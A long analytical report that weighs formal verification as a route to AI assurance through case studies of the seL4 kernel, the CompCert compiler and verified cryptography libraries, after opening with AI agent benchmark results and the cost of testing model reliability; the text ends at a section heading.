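AI agents score lower on paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 freelance projects in fields like architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the paid professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the test first appeared. The Decoder gives a slightly later figure of 16.1 per cent. Progress has been very fast, but clients would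 still have rejected about five projects in six. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

Even these tests may overstate the models' ability. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job. Developers may also have trained their models on benchmark questions. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks central to the ability scale. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one method it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 59 to 32 per cent. Some of the apparent speed of progress in general models could therefore come from familiarity with the tests.

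Falling prices make it cheaper to demonstrate that a model is reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. That many questions would have cost $9,000 at o3's price of 30 cents each, but cost $12 at Luna's price. A grid simulation would cost more than a science question, but a developer could still test a general model extensively for far less than the price of a proof, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

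That record would satisfy many buyers and is probably a proof's most serious competition. But it applies only if real use resembles the tests. It is least reliable against attackers, who look for inputs the testers left out and will use the same cheap models to find them.

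## The seL4 operating-system kernel

Testing is weakest against attackers, and the most damaging place to attack a computer is the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware. In July 2009, a team at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, finished proving that the C code of its seL4 kernel meets the specification. seL4 contains no AI, but it has competed with kernels that lack such a proof for more than fifteen years, long enough to show what a guarantee requires and whether it attracts customers.

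Linux keeps device drivers, file systems and network code inside its kernel. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 30,000 lines in the Linux scheduler alone, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next. seL4 is a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C in total. It keeps programs apart, passes messages between them and checks permissions, while drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or a device only if it holds a "capability" for it, a token that the kernel stores and no program can forge.

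### What the proof shows

The proof in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines states what each operation does. An executable specification of 13,000 lines, which a tool translated from a prototype written in Haskell, describes how the kernel does it. The third is the C code itself. The team proved that the executable specification conforms to the abstract one, and the C code to the executable one. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow its buffers.

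Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. For example, if an item in a list points forward to a second item, the second must point back to the first. The team proved more than 150 invariants. For each one, it had to show that no part of the kernel breaks it, including code that doesn't use the data the invariant describes.

The specification itself could still be flawed, so the team also proved security properties of the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brings these proofs together. The properties include integrity, which means that a program cannot change anything it has no authority to change, and confidentiality, which means that information does not flow between programs that the system's designer has separated. Confidentiality holds only if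 the designer configures the system to close certain channels, and the proof does not cover leaks through the processor's caches.

In 2009 the team also had to trust the compiler, which turns C into the binary instructions a processor runs. An automated tool chain later removed that need. According to microkerneldude, Gernot Heiser's blog, it converts both the C code and the binary into a common intermediate language, so properties proved of the C code also hold for the binary. The team still had to trust some hand-written assembly code, the boot code, cache management, and the hardware.

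The guarantee also depended on the customer's chip. In 2014 the proofs covered the versions of the kernel for two generations of ARM processor, but not the version for Intel's x86 chips, though that was also carefully designed.

### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues published an unusually detailed account of the labour in 2014.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
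| General tools and libraries for proof | 9 |
| Specifications and proof of the C code | 11.5 |
| Proof of a faster path for messages | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof of the binary | 2 |
| Specification and proof of how access rights are set up | 2 |

The first three items total 22.7 person-years, and the whole list comes to 31.2. Published totals for seL4 differ partly because they include different proofs.

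Proving the C code correct took about nine times as much work as writing the kernel. By 2009 the proof ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages.

The kernel and its first proof cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line. A firm that put the kernel in a million cars could recover that sum at about $3 a car. A standard estimating program predicts that a conventional team would need four person-years for a kernel like seL4 with no special assurance, so the first proof made the project nearly six times as costly. The team, by then experienced, forecast that a second kernel would take eight person-years, or $127 per line, because it could reuse the tools and methods. That would still be double the conventional cost.

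Heiser defends seL4's cost in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), saying it was only two to three times that of Pistachio, an unverified microkernel from a similar university setting. The effort figures support his claim if the nine person-years spent on general tools are excluded, which leaves 13.7 person-years for seL4 compared with about six for Pistachio.

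seL4 looks cheap compared with other high-assurance software. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has seven levels. By an industry rule of thumb, software certified to the sixth level costs $1,000 per line, although even the seventh does not require a formal link between the design and the code. At that rate, software of seL4's size would cost $8.7 million, nearly three times what seL4 cost. The 2009 paper gave the rate as $10,000 per line, which implied a cost of $87 million, but in 2014 the team called that rate an embarrassing typo.

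The money also paid for many bug fixes. Student projects and work on an x86 version had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and a good share of the bugs could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

### The cost of changing a proved kernel

A developer who changes the kernel has to repair the proof, and the size of the change is a poor predictor of the work involved. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new operation that combined several existing ones also took a day to write, but its proof took about a week.

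Other changes took far more work. To make replies to messages more efficient, the team introduced single-use capabilities that the kernel creates and deletes as it runs. The change affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke assumptions throughout the proof and took about one person-year to verify. Adding interrupts and a full memory-management system took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

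Some seL4 features have waited years for verification. Cars and aircraft need a kernel that can stop a less important program from taking processor time that a critical one needs. In 2018, researchers described a version of seL4 that does this, but Heiser and colleagues reported in 2025 that its verification was still in progress. Frontier AI developers release several generations of models in that time. Customers who need this feature could use the new kernel without a complete proof or keep to the older one.

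The completed proof offsets some of these costs, because the developers no longer have to fix places where the C code departs from its specification. Most software projects need such repairs indefinitely.

### Running speed

Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so the usual measure of speed is the number of processor cycles a message takes. Klein and colleagues compared seL4 with OKL4, a related but unverified kernel, on the same ARM board.

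| Kernel | Cycles per one-way message |
|---|---|
| OKL4 2.1, with hand-written assembly code | 206 |
| seL4 in 2009, before the proof of its fast path | 224 |
| seL4 after the proof exposed defects in that path | 259 |
| seL4 in 2014, verified | 227 |
| seL4 in 2014, fastest unverified version | 188 |

The verified kernel was 10 per cent slower than OKL4 and 21 per cent slower than its own best unverified version. The increase from 224 to 259 came from adding checks that the code should already have contained, so the earlier version was faster partly because of bugs. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the optimisations that produced the figure of 188. They had not done so because many of the gains were small or specific to one processor, and each would need more proof work.

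In a later independent test on an Intel machine, seL4 was much faster than two unverified microkernels. *SkyBridge* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that a message and its reply took 986 cycles on seL4, 2,717 on Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. Zircon copied each message inefficiently and could be interrupted partway through, but neither problem is related to proof. The seL4 Foundation's *Performance* page, generated in November 2026, claims that seL4 outperforms other microkernels by a factor of 2 to 10.

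Earlier attempts to make kernels verifiable slowed them down greatly, and by comparison seL4 has almost no slowdown. In the 1970s, researchers at UCLA simplified a kernel so that it could be verified, which made it about ten times slower. Verisoft, a later German project that tried to verify a whole system from the hardware upwards, accepted a kernel that was about a hundred times slower.

In 2014, verification still had one substantial drawback, a slower guaranteed response to interrupts. seL4 mostly does not handle interrupts while it is working, because a kernel that can stop halfway through an operation is much harder to verify. The longest delay the team observed was 95 microseconds, but the limit it could guarantee was 481. The team estimated that without the need for verification it could have reduced that limit to about 60, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial rival. A device that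 had to respond within 100 microseconds could not rely on the proved kernel, even though seL4 would probably have met the deadline in practice.

Unverified designs also continue to improve. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built safeL4, a microkernel written in the programming language Rust. Its basic operations are on average 1.9 times faster than seL4's. seL4 relies on the processor to keep programs apart, and switching in and out of the kernel takes 139 of the 379 cycles it needs to reach a protected object. safeL4 runs everything in one memory space and relies on Rust's rules to separate programs, so the Rust compiler must also be trusted. safeL4 is faster because it gives up hardware isolation, so a version of seL4 without a proof would still be slower.

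### Red teams against a quadcopter and a helicopter

The most demanding public trial of seL4 was HACMS, the DARPA programme behind ARIA's interest in verified software. The programme began with four vehicles, and according to AFCEA, a defence communications association, professional attackers led by Draper Laboratories spent a month on each and took over all four.

Researchers then developed their methods on a hobbyist's quadcopter, and Boeing engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that everyone could work on the quadcopter, while only Boeing's staff had access to the helicopter. According to DARPA, the team used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The team also divided the mission computer into partitions and used seL4 to keep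 them apart.

At the end of the programme, the attackers tried to take over the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick supposedly inserted during maintenance. *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) reports that they compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. The pilots said they could not tell the difference when flying the new version. DARPA later invited anyone at the hacking convention DEF CON to try to break into the HACMS system, and nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine.

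This is good evidence that seL4 works as part of a real vehicle, but weaker evidence that the proofs were necessary. HACMS also introduced safer programming languages and a new architecture. It compared the result with the original helicopter software, whose designers had focused on safety, not security. A careful rewrite with partitions but no proofs might have stopped the same attackers, but nobody appears to have tested one against them.

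### Adoption since 2009

The HACMS team also put seL4 into two US Army ground vehicles, a small robot and a self-driving heavy transporter, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. In 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier. Commercial electric cars were using seL4 by 2024, fifteen years after the proof. But Heiser and colleagues, several of whom have worked on seL4 for years, write that it is still "not widely deployed". They add that several deployment projects seem to have been abandoned a few years after starting.

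In 2021, CSIRO, the national science agency that had absorbed NICTA, withdrew its support for the researchers, who continued their work at the University of New South Wales. The seL4 Foundation, formed in 2020 under the Linux Foundation, now maintains the kernel. A product with large commercial revenues would probably have depended less on one public agency.

Public money is still important to work on seL4. Heiser and colleagues have built LionsOS, an operating system on top of seL4, with support from DARPA, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates and the American arm of the electric-car maker NIO, the only private company among the project's funders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also funded some of the groundwork.

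### Why Linux spread and seL4 did not

Linux runs most of the world's servers and, through Android, most of its smartphones. seL4 is used far less widely, but the cost of the proof can't be the direct reason, because taxpayers paid most of it and anyone can download the kernel for free. Given the measurements, slow messages are not a convincing reason either.

seL4 differs from Linux in being a microkernel as well as in having a proof, and buyers were rejecting microkernels long before a verified one was available. Xu and colleagues observe that microkernels have stayed mainly in embedded and safety-critical systems, such as the computers inside vehicles and machines. In the 1990s IBM tried to build a general operating system on Mach, a microkernel with no proof, and the project was an expensive failure.

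Heiser and colleagues blame the amount of work that seL4 leaves to its users. seL4 provides no files or network connections, and its users must manage all of the machine's memory, including the kernel's. Heiser and colleagues call it the "assembly language of operating systems" and say it is too difficult for most industrial developers. A company that chooses Linux gets existing drivers and applications.

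The proof is partly responsible for the services seL4 lacks. Leaving decisions about memory to users made the kernel easier to reason about, and adding the missing services to it would have required a prohibitive amount of proof work. Heiser and colleagues cite research showing that proof effort grows with the square of specification size. The seL4-specific proof took 11 person-years, so a kernel with a specification ten times as large would need about 1,100. Ten separate modules of seL4's size would need only 110 if their connections stayed simple. The guarantee therefore limited seL4's features rather than its speed, and customers had to supply the missing services themselves.

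LionsOS is an attempt to provide the operating-system services that seL4 leaves to developers. On one core of an ARM processor, it handled network traffic at a full gigabit per second with about a third of the core's capacity unused, while Linux reached its limit at half that rate. It was slower than Linux at reading more than five small files from the same directory, because it does not yet cache their locations. A second-year student wrote the first network driver that followed the LionsOS design, less than 18 months after writing her first program. For less critical devices, developers can run an existing Linux driver inside a virtual machine, which takes a few weeks of work for each class of device.

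seL4 has arguably failed commercially. Its defenders can reply that it was never meant to replace Linux on laptops and phones, and LionsOS is likewise aimed only at embedded systems, but seL4 is not widely deployed in embedded systems either. A better defence is that customers wanted the guarantee but couldn't build a product around it. The abandoned projects support this, since the organisations behind them were interested enough to start. But they are also consistent with buyers who liked the idea of assurance until they saw what the rest of the system would cost.

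LionsOS should help to show whether difficulty was the main obstacle to adoption. If it was, an easier system with good performance ought to find customers within a few years. If LionsOS doesn't, weak demand for assurance becomes the more likely explanation.

Those customers will get a narrower guarantee than the kernel's reputation might suggest. Heiser and colleagues designed LionsOS to be verified but have left most of the verification for later, though they report that one fast network driver already has a proof. The protections in their demonstration shop terminal depend on about 3,100 lines of code outside the kernel being correct. The terminal also uses 66,000 lines of library code, mostly from other systems, and relies on seL4 to stop faults there from spreading. A flaw in that library code could still stop the terminal from taking payments.

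## The CompCert compiler

A compiler can introduce errors when it translates correct C code into machine instructions, so the first seL4 proof had to assume that the compiler worked. For example, the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04 mistranslated a short function that tested whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled function returned "true". Studying the source code could not have revealed the fault, because the source code was correct.

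Miscompilations like this often come from optimisation, in which the compiler rewrites a program to run faster. Each rewrite is valid only under certain conditions. A compiler can shorten "x is 0 or x is less than 5" to "x is less than 5", because 0 is less than 5. LLVM, another free compiler, once applied the same rule to "x is 0 or x is less than −3" and lost the case where x is 0. It had compared 0 and −3 as if neither could be negative.

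Xavier Leroy and colleagues at INRIA, a French public research institute, built a C compiler called CompCert and proved that its translation and optimisation steps are free of such errors. CompCert does the same job as GCC and LLVM, so comparing it with them is more direct than comparing seL4 with Linux, which differ in much more than the proof.

### The theorem

In plain words, the theorem in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) is that the compiled program behaves as the source program does, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour and CompCert reports no error. Formally, for every source program *S*, compiled program *C* and behaviour *B* that does not "go wrong",

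if Comp(*S*) = OK(*C*) and *S* ⇓ *B*, then *C* ⇓ *B*.

Here *S* ⇓ *B* means that running *S* produces behaviour *B*. A behaviour includes whether the program stops and everything it reads or writes, but not how long it takes or how much memory it uses. A control program that CompCert translates correctly could therefore still miss its deadlines.

Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. Similarly, a gatekeeper that blocked every action would satisfy a safety theorem but be useless. CompCert's developers rely on ordinary testing to show that it accepts the programs people want to compile.

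Undefined behaviour means an operation to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as writing to the third element of a two-element array. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) explains that the compiled program may then do no harm, or may overwrite the address at which it should continue and behave unpredictably. The programmer has to rule out such operations by other means. One is Astrée, an analyser that reports every possible error of this kind in a program, along with some false alarms.

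In 2009, CompCert translated programs in 14 passes. For each pass, the team proved that every step of the original program corresponds to steps of the translated program with the same inputs and outputs. Chaining these results together proves the theorem for the whole compiler.

In one pass of the compiler, Leroy proved a small checker correct instead of the algorithm itself. The pass decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers, and two values that the program needs at the same time can't share one. A good arrangement is hard to find, so unproved code searches for one. The checker then tests three simple conditions, and compilation stops if any of them fails. This is a gatekeeper on a small scale, and it has the advantage of a wrapper, because developers can improve the search without proving the new algorithm correct. It works so well because a correct arrangement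 can be defined in a few lines, unlike most things people want from an AI.

### The parts outside the proof

The 2009 proof did not cover the parser, which reads the C text, or the assembler and linker, which produce the final file. Users also had to trust Coq, the software that checked the proof, and the tools that turned the proved code into a working compiler. Leroy thought the most delicate assumption was that his formal descriptions of C and the PowerPC processor matched the real ones. AbsInt, the German company that now sells CompCert, later used a commercial test suite to check the description of C. AbsInt's chief executive did not expect the tests to find bugs in the verified code.

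The team has since extended the proof to the parser, in 2014, and the type checker, in 2015. According to the CompCert manual, the proof now covers about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations. It still does not cover some early simplification of the source code, preprocessing, assembling or linking. Preprocessing, which merges files and expands abbreviations, has no mathematical specification to prove it against. A separate tool, Valex, compares the final file with the assembly code.

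### Cost and speed

The whole development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms made up 14 per cent of those lines, the language descriptions 10 per cent and the proof 76 per cent, so there were between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2018, according to Kästner and colleagues, the proof had grown to 100,000 lines and six person-years. France's national research agency supported the early work, so taxpayers paid at least part of the cost, as they did for seL4.

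GCC users can choose an optimisation level from 0 (none) to 3. Leroy compared the speed of compiled programs on a PowerPC machine. The later figures in the table come from CompCert's manual, except the level 3 figure, which comes from AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*.

| GCC setting | CompCert's code in 2009 | CompCert's code in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | More than twice as fast | About twice as fast |
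| Level 1 | 7% slower | About 10% slower |
| Level 2 | 12% slower | – |
| Level 3 | – | 20% slower |

Leroy wrote a small set of test programs because the standard ones used features of C that CompCert could not yet handle. The manual's most detailed tests used a different processor and a much newer GCC. The comparison over time is therefore loose, but it suggests that the performance gap between CompCert and GCC's first level of optimisation has stayed roughly the same. The gap is wider for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic, such as neural networks, because CompCert still does not optimise loops.

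### Random tests of eleven compilers

The best evidence about what the proof achieved comes from University of Utah researchers who tested CompCert for bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. The method works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves open.

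Over three years, the team tested GCC, LLVM, three other open-source compilers, five commercial products and CompCert. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. The team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. The other nine compilers account for about 44 bugs, but the lower count doesn't show that they were better, because the team found miscompilations and crashes in every commercial product within hours and usually reported a few faults to each vendor before moving on.

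Yang and colleagues found six miscompilations in CompCert's unproved front end. In one case, a comparison that should have been true came out false. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues also found two cases in which CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor had left out this limit, so the proof could not rule out the mistake. The assembler caught it, and no faulty program resulted.

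"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no errors in CompCert's middle end, which does most of the optimising. Every other compiler tested had errors there, including 49 in GCC and 75 in LLVM. By early 2011, after six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested that Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, could not get to miscompile anything.

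The proof explains this better than CompCert's simplicity does. CompCert optimises less than GCC and so has fewer places to go wrong, but TCC, a far simpler compiler with hardly any optimisation, was much buggier than GCC. Csmith did not test floating-point arithmetic, so its results give no evidence about that part of CompCert.

The same study helped CompCert's rivals, GCC and LLVM. LLVM 1.9 produced wrong code for about 0.2 per cent of Csmith's test programs. LLVM 2.8 did so for about 0.0002 per cent, after its developers had fixed dozens of the reported bugs. Some of this improvement probably applies only to the kinds of program that Csmith writes. But each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, and all users of both compilers got the fixes free.

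### Nuclear generators and aircraft

INRIA released CompCert to the public in 2008. Researchers can use it for free, but commercial users need a licence, which AbsInt has sold under an agreement with INRIA since 2014.

One early customer was MTU, a German maker of diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, these engines supply power to help control and cool the reactor. MTU had used an ordinary commercial compiler with a good record, but new bugs still turned up occasionally, and for each one MTU's engineers had to assess the risk and sometimes change their code. When the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could either pay it to check whether bugs found in later versions were also in the old one, or put a newer version through an expensive validation suite. Kästner and colleagues, who include MTU staff, say neither option was satisfactory.

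Indes, which distributes CompCert, says that MTU qualified the compiler under a nuclear software standard in 2017 and that the switch reduced development time and costs. Indes has an interest in saying so, but the saving is plausible given what MTU was spending on its old compiler.

CompCert's speed was also an advantage for some of these customers. Makers of the most critical aircraft software have often switched optimisation off so that engineers can check the compiled code by hand against predictable patterns. This makes programs slower and doesn't rule out compiler errors, since Yang and colleagues found two miscompilations in GCC and nine in LLVM with optimisation off. Code compiled by CompCert runs about twice as fast as unoptimised code.

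Airbus evaluated CompCert for flight-control software by measuring worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long a program can take. Average speed matters less because the software has to meet its deadline every time. Airbus ran its existing compiler without optimisation. AbsInt now lists Airbus as deploying CompCert in several undisclosed projects in Toulouse, which suggests the results were acceptable. Indes, in its list of CompCert users, quotes a finding that worst-case processor load was about 28 per cent lower with CompCert than with a conventional compiler, mainly because the programs used memory better.

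In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)* (2026), this was the first time that the choice of compiler could count towards the certification of critical avionics software. AbsInt says that checks on the source code can now replace some tests of the compiled code. The theorem made the qualification possible, but it still took what the CompCert project calls "a huge effort" and came almost 17 years after Leroy's paper.

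### Why most developers use GCC or LLVM

The main reason, according to the CompCert manual, is that in everyday software, bugs introduced by the compiler are negligible compared with those already in the source code. A phone app developer who switched to CompCert would see almost no reduction in crashes, and the app might run more slowly.

A commercial developer would also have to buy a licence, whereas GCC and LLVM are free. CompCert compiles only C, so it can't be used for the large amount of software written in C++. Yang and colleagues found it hard to imagine a verified compiler for the C++ standard then in preparation because it was so complex. CompCert also supports only a few processor families, though these include the common x86, ARM, PowerPC and RISC-V families.

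CompCert has gained features slowly. It added 64-bit integers in 2013 and full support for 64-bit processors in 2017, and it could not compile some unusual but legal forms of C's "switch" statement until late 2022. Anyone who adds a feature or optimisation to the verified part must also extend the proof, and few compiler developers know how to do that. The two most recent releases were modest. Version 3.16, in September 2025, improved some optimisations and added support for programs that can run from any location in memory. Version 3.17, in February 2026, mostly fixed small bugs. Several of those bugs were in how CompCert interprets C source before the verified passes begin, the same stage where Csmith found its miscompilations 15 years earlier.

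### Competing with a free and faster rival

CompCert never caught up with GCC in speed or range, but it found customers because they weren't free to use GCC's full optimisation. An aircraft maker that has to switch optimisation off in an ordinary compiler can recover most of the lost speed with CompCert, because its optimisations are proven correct, so the safety tax is negative. Each new version of an ordinary compiler also meant more validation work for MTU, which gave it a further reason not to care how fast rival compilers improved.

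A verified AI controller could benefit in the same way if grid operators let a frontier model act only after a person had approved each order. But if they lifted that restriction, the controller would have to compete on ability and price, where CompCert's record is much less encouraging.

CompCert was also easier to adopt than seL4. It runs from the same kind of command line as other C compilers and its output mostly links with theirs, so a customer can replace one tool and keep the rest. This probably helps explain why a small company can make a business of selling it.

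GCC with a wrapper that checks its output may eventually compete with CompCert more strongly than GCC alone. Yang and colleagues noted that verified compilers would be largely unnecessary if a tool could prove, for large programs, that two compiled versions are equivalent. Developers could then use the fastest compiler available and check its output each time, much as the seL4 team already does for its small kernel. For larger programs, the checker would have to handle all of GCC's optimisations, and whenever it could not confirm that a translation was correct, the developer would have to switch off some of the optimisations that made GCC attractive.

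## Verified cryptography in browsers and cloud services

CompCert stayed a niche product, but verified code has widely replaced ordinary code in cryptography. Chrome, Firefox, the Linux kernel and Amazon's cloud services all run encryption routines with machine-checked proofs. *Fiat Cryptography*, a slide deck by the team behind one family of these routines, estimates that "probably over 95%" of browsers' encrypted (HTTPS) connections to websites use the team's code.

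When a browser opens such a connection, it and the website must first agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. They usually do this with arithmetic on an elliptic curve, typically Curve25519 or P-256, using whole numbers about 256 bits long.

*Project Everest* (2025), a retrospective on a verification project that Microsoft Research began in 2016, gives several reasons why routines like these suit proof unusually well. A short mathematical formula defines the right answer, the code is small enough for existing tools, and a tiny flaw in the code can destroy the security of everything built on it. Cryptography also slows down the programs that use it, so engineers optimise the code until hardly anyone can follow it. The routines rarely need to do anything new, because browsers and servers everywhere rely on the same standard.

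### Fiat Cryptography

A 64-bit processor can't hold a 255-bit number in one piece, so programmers split it into "limbs", such as five of 51 bits each. Multiplying two such numbers takes 25 small multiplications. The program then adds up the results, carries between limbs and reduces the total modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by this prime, the program can multiply the bits above the 255th by 19 and add the result to the lowest bits. A 32-bit chip needs ten limbs, alternately 26 and 25 bits long, and other primes need different layouts. Experts used to write each version by hand.

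Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (2019), generate the code and its proof together, in three stages:

1. They write one general algorithm in the proof assistant Coq, for numbers with any count of limbs and no limit on the size of a limb, and prove that it gives the right answer.
2. A user chooses a prime and a processor. The tool then works out in advance everything that doesn't depend on the secret inputs, which leaves a plain sequence of additions and multiplications.
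3. The tool calculates the largest value each intermediate result can reach and gives it enough bits to hold that value. It then prints the program in C.

The third stage prevents a mistake people easily make. Erbsen and colleagues quote an exchange about OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, in which a developer found that several comments reading "doesn't overflow" were wrong. The first fix was also wrong, and a later one made the code slightly slower on some processors.

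Generating the code also makes the proof reusable. In an earlier project, multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 needed 27 times as many hand-written assertions as multiplication modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the algorithm was the same. Fiat Cryptography covered 80 primes with a few general algorithms. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this kind of saving in effort for guaranteed-safe AI. It is possible here because the problems differ only in a few numbers.

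### HACL* and s2n-bignum

HACL*, the cryptographic library from Project Everest, covers a wider range of routines, including hashing and signatures. Researchers at Microsoft, INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University wrote its code, specifications and proofs in the language F*, and an automated solver did much of the proving. Another tool translates the code into C. The library gives secret numbers a special type, and F* rejects any program that divides by a secret, branches on it or uses it to choose a memory address, because an attacker could then learn something about the secret by measuring the running time.

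About 245,000 lines of source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, or fewer than two lines of source for each line of output. seL4 needed 23 lines of proof for each line of C. This comparison overstates HACL*'s advantage because its tools turn one general routine into many similar ones, but being able to do that is a real benefit of working on cryptography. Firefox, Linux, the programming language Python and the private-network software WireGuard all use code from the project.

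Amazon Web Services (AWS) verifies finished machine code instead. Its s2n-bignum library includes a routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers. The specification assumes the numbers *a* and *b* are in memory when the routine starts, and requires *a* × *b* to be in the output area when it ends, with nothing else changed except registers the routine may use. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* explains that engineers run the instructions on symbols instead of particular numbers, then use the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that the resulting formula equals *a* × *b*. They don't have to trust a compiler, because the proof covers the machine code itself.

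Microsoft, Amazon and Apple paid for much of this kind of work without a regulator requiring it. When a cloud company runs the same routine billions of times, a proof can cost very little per run.

### Faster code

Verified cryptography has often matched or beaten competing code. The first three rows of the table come from Erbsen and colleagues, the RSA figures from Amazon Science and the last row from slides by AWS (2024). RSA is an older encryption method, and Graviton2 is an Amazon processor.

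| Operation | Rival or earlier code | Verified code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve25519, 64-bit code | 151,586 cycles | 152,195 cycles | Equal |
| Curve25519, 32-bit code | 529,812 cycles | 310,585 cycles | 1.7 times as fast |
| P-256 point addition | About 550 cycles | 1,143 cycles | Half as fast |
| RSA signing, 2,048-bit key, Graviton2 | 299 per second | 541 per second | 81% faster |
| RSA signing, 4,096-bit key, Graviton2 | 42 per second | 81 per second | 94% faster |
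| Curve25519, Graviton2 | 6,497 per second | 12,868 per second | 98% faster |

The RSA gains came from changes to the code, not from the proof itself. The code uses a multiplication method that replaces slow multiplications with quick additions, and it moves some of the work to the processor's vector unit. A team could have written the same code without a proof, but it might not have dared to release it. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that optimisations to its cryptographic libraries often used to need months of review.

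AWS has an interest in claiming that proof makes optimised code fit to use, but Project Everest supplies better evidence for the claim. In 2017 researchers published a very fast version of Curve25519 for newer Intel chips. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and WireGuard were interested until testing turned up several bugs. The Everest team then built and verified a version of the same design, which was faster than every other implementation known at the time, including the original.

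Google's engineers had a similar experience with BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome. They knew that lookup tables would speed up some Curve25519 operations but hadn't thought it worth rewriting and reviewing the assembly code by hand. They used Fiat Cryptography to generate a new version, without consulting the tool's developers, and it ran more than twice as fast as the old one.

The fastest code can still be hard to verify. BoringSSL's developers initially kept an unverified assembly version of P-256 for servers that needed the speed. Amazon's engineers used an automatic optimiser called SLOTHY to raise the RSA gains for the same two key sizes to between 95 and 120 per cent, but left that version out of their library because it was hard to verify. They have since managed to verify SLOTHY-optimised code for ML-KEM, a newer method of agreeing on keys. According to *Formally Verified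 Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, this code runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast on Graviton processors as earlier implementations.

Another solution is to run an unproved search and check its output, as CompCert does when it assigns registers. BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* page describes assembly code that an optimiser called CryptOpt produced and a separate validator checked. Project Everest used proven transformations in a similar search, and its encryption code outperformed OpenSSL's by up to 27 per cent on individual processors.

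### Apple's library and its updates

In May 2026 Apple published proofs for part of corecrypto, the cryptographic library on its more than 2.5 billion active devices. The proofs cover ML-KEM and a signature method, ML-DSA, both meant to withstand quantum computers. Apple's engineers first modelled the C code in a specification language and used a tool to check that the model matched the code. They then proved, in more than 50,000 steps, that the model agreed with the official standard. They also proved that each hand-written assembly routine did the same as the C routine it replaced.

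The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. In rare cases the program would have produced wrong results, and Apple says its existing tests would not have detected the error. Apple still relies on the compiler for the C code and on ordinary testing for some message lengths.

Inc. Russia reports that Apple has to be conservative with updates because the audits take so long. Apple's account only partly supports this. Apple says it is conservative about adding code to corecrypto because a critical bug could affect every app that depends on the library, which would be a reason for caution even without proofs. It also says that its engineers can replace routines one at a time and that the method supports rapid changes. Neither source compares update times before and after verification, so the slowdown is plausible but unconfirmed.

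### Errors in libraries described as verified

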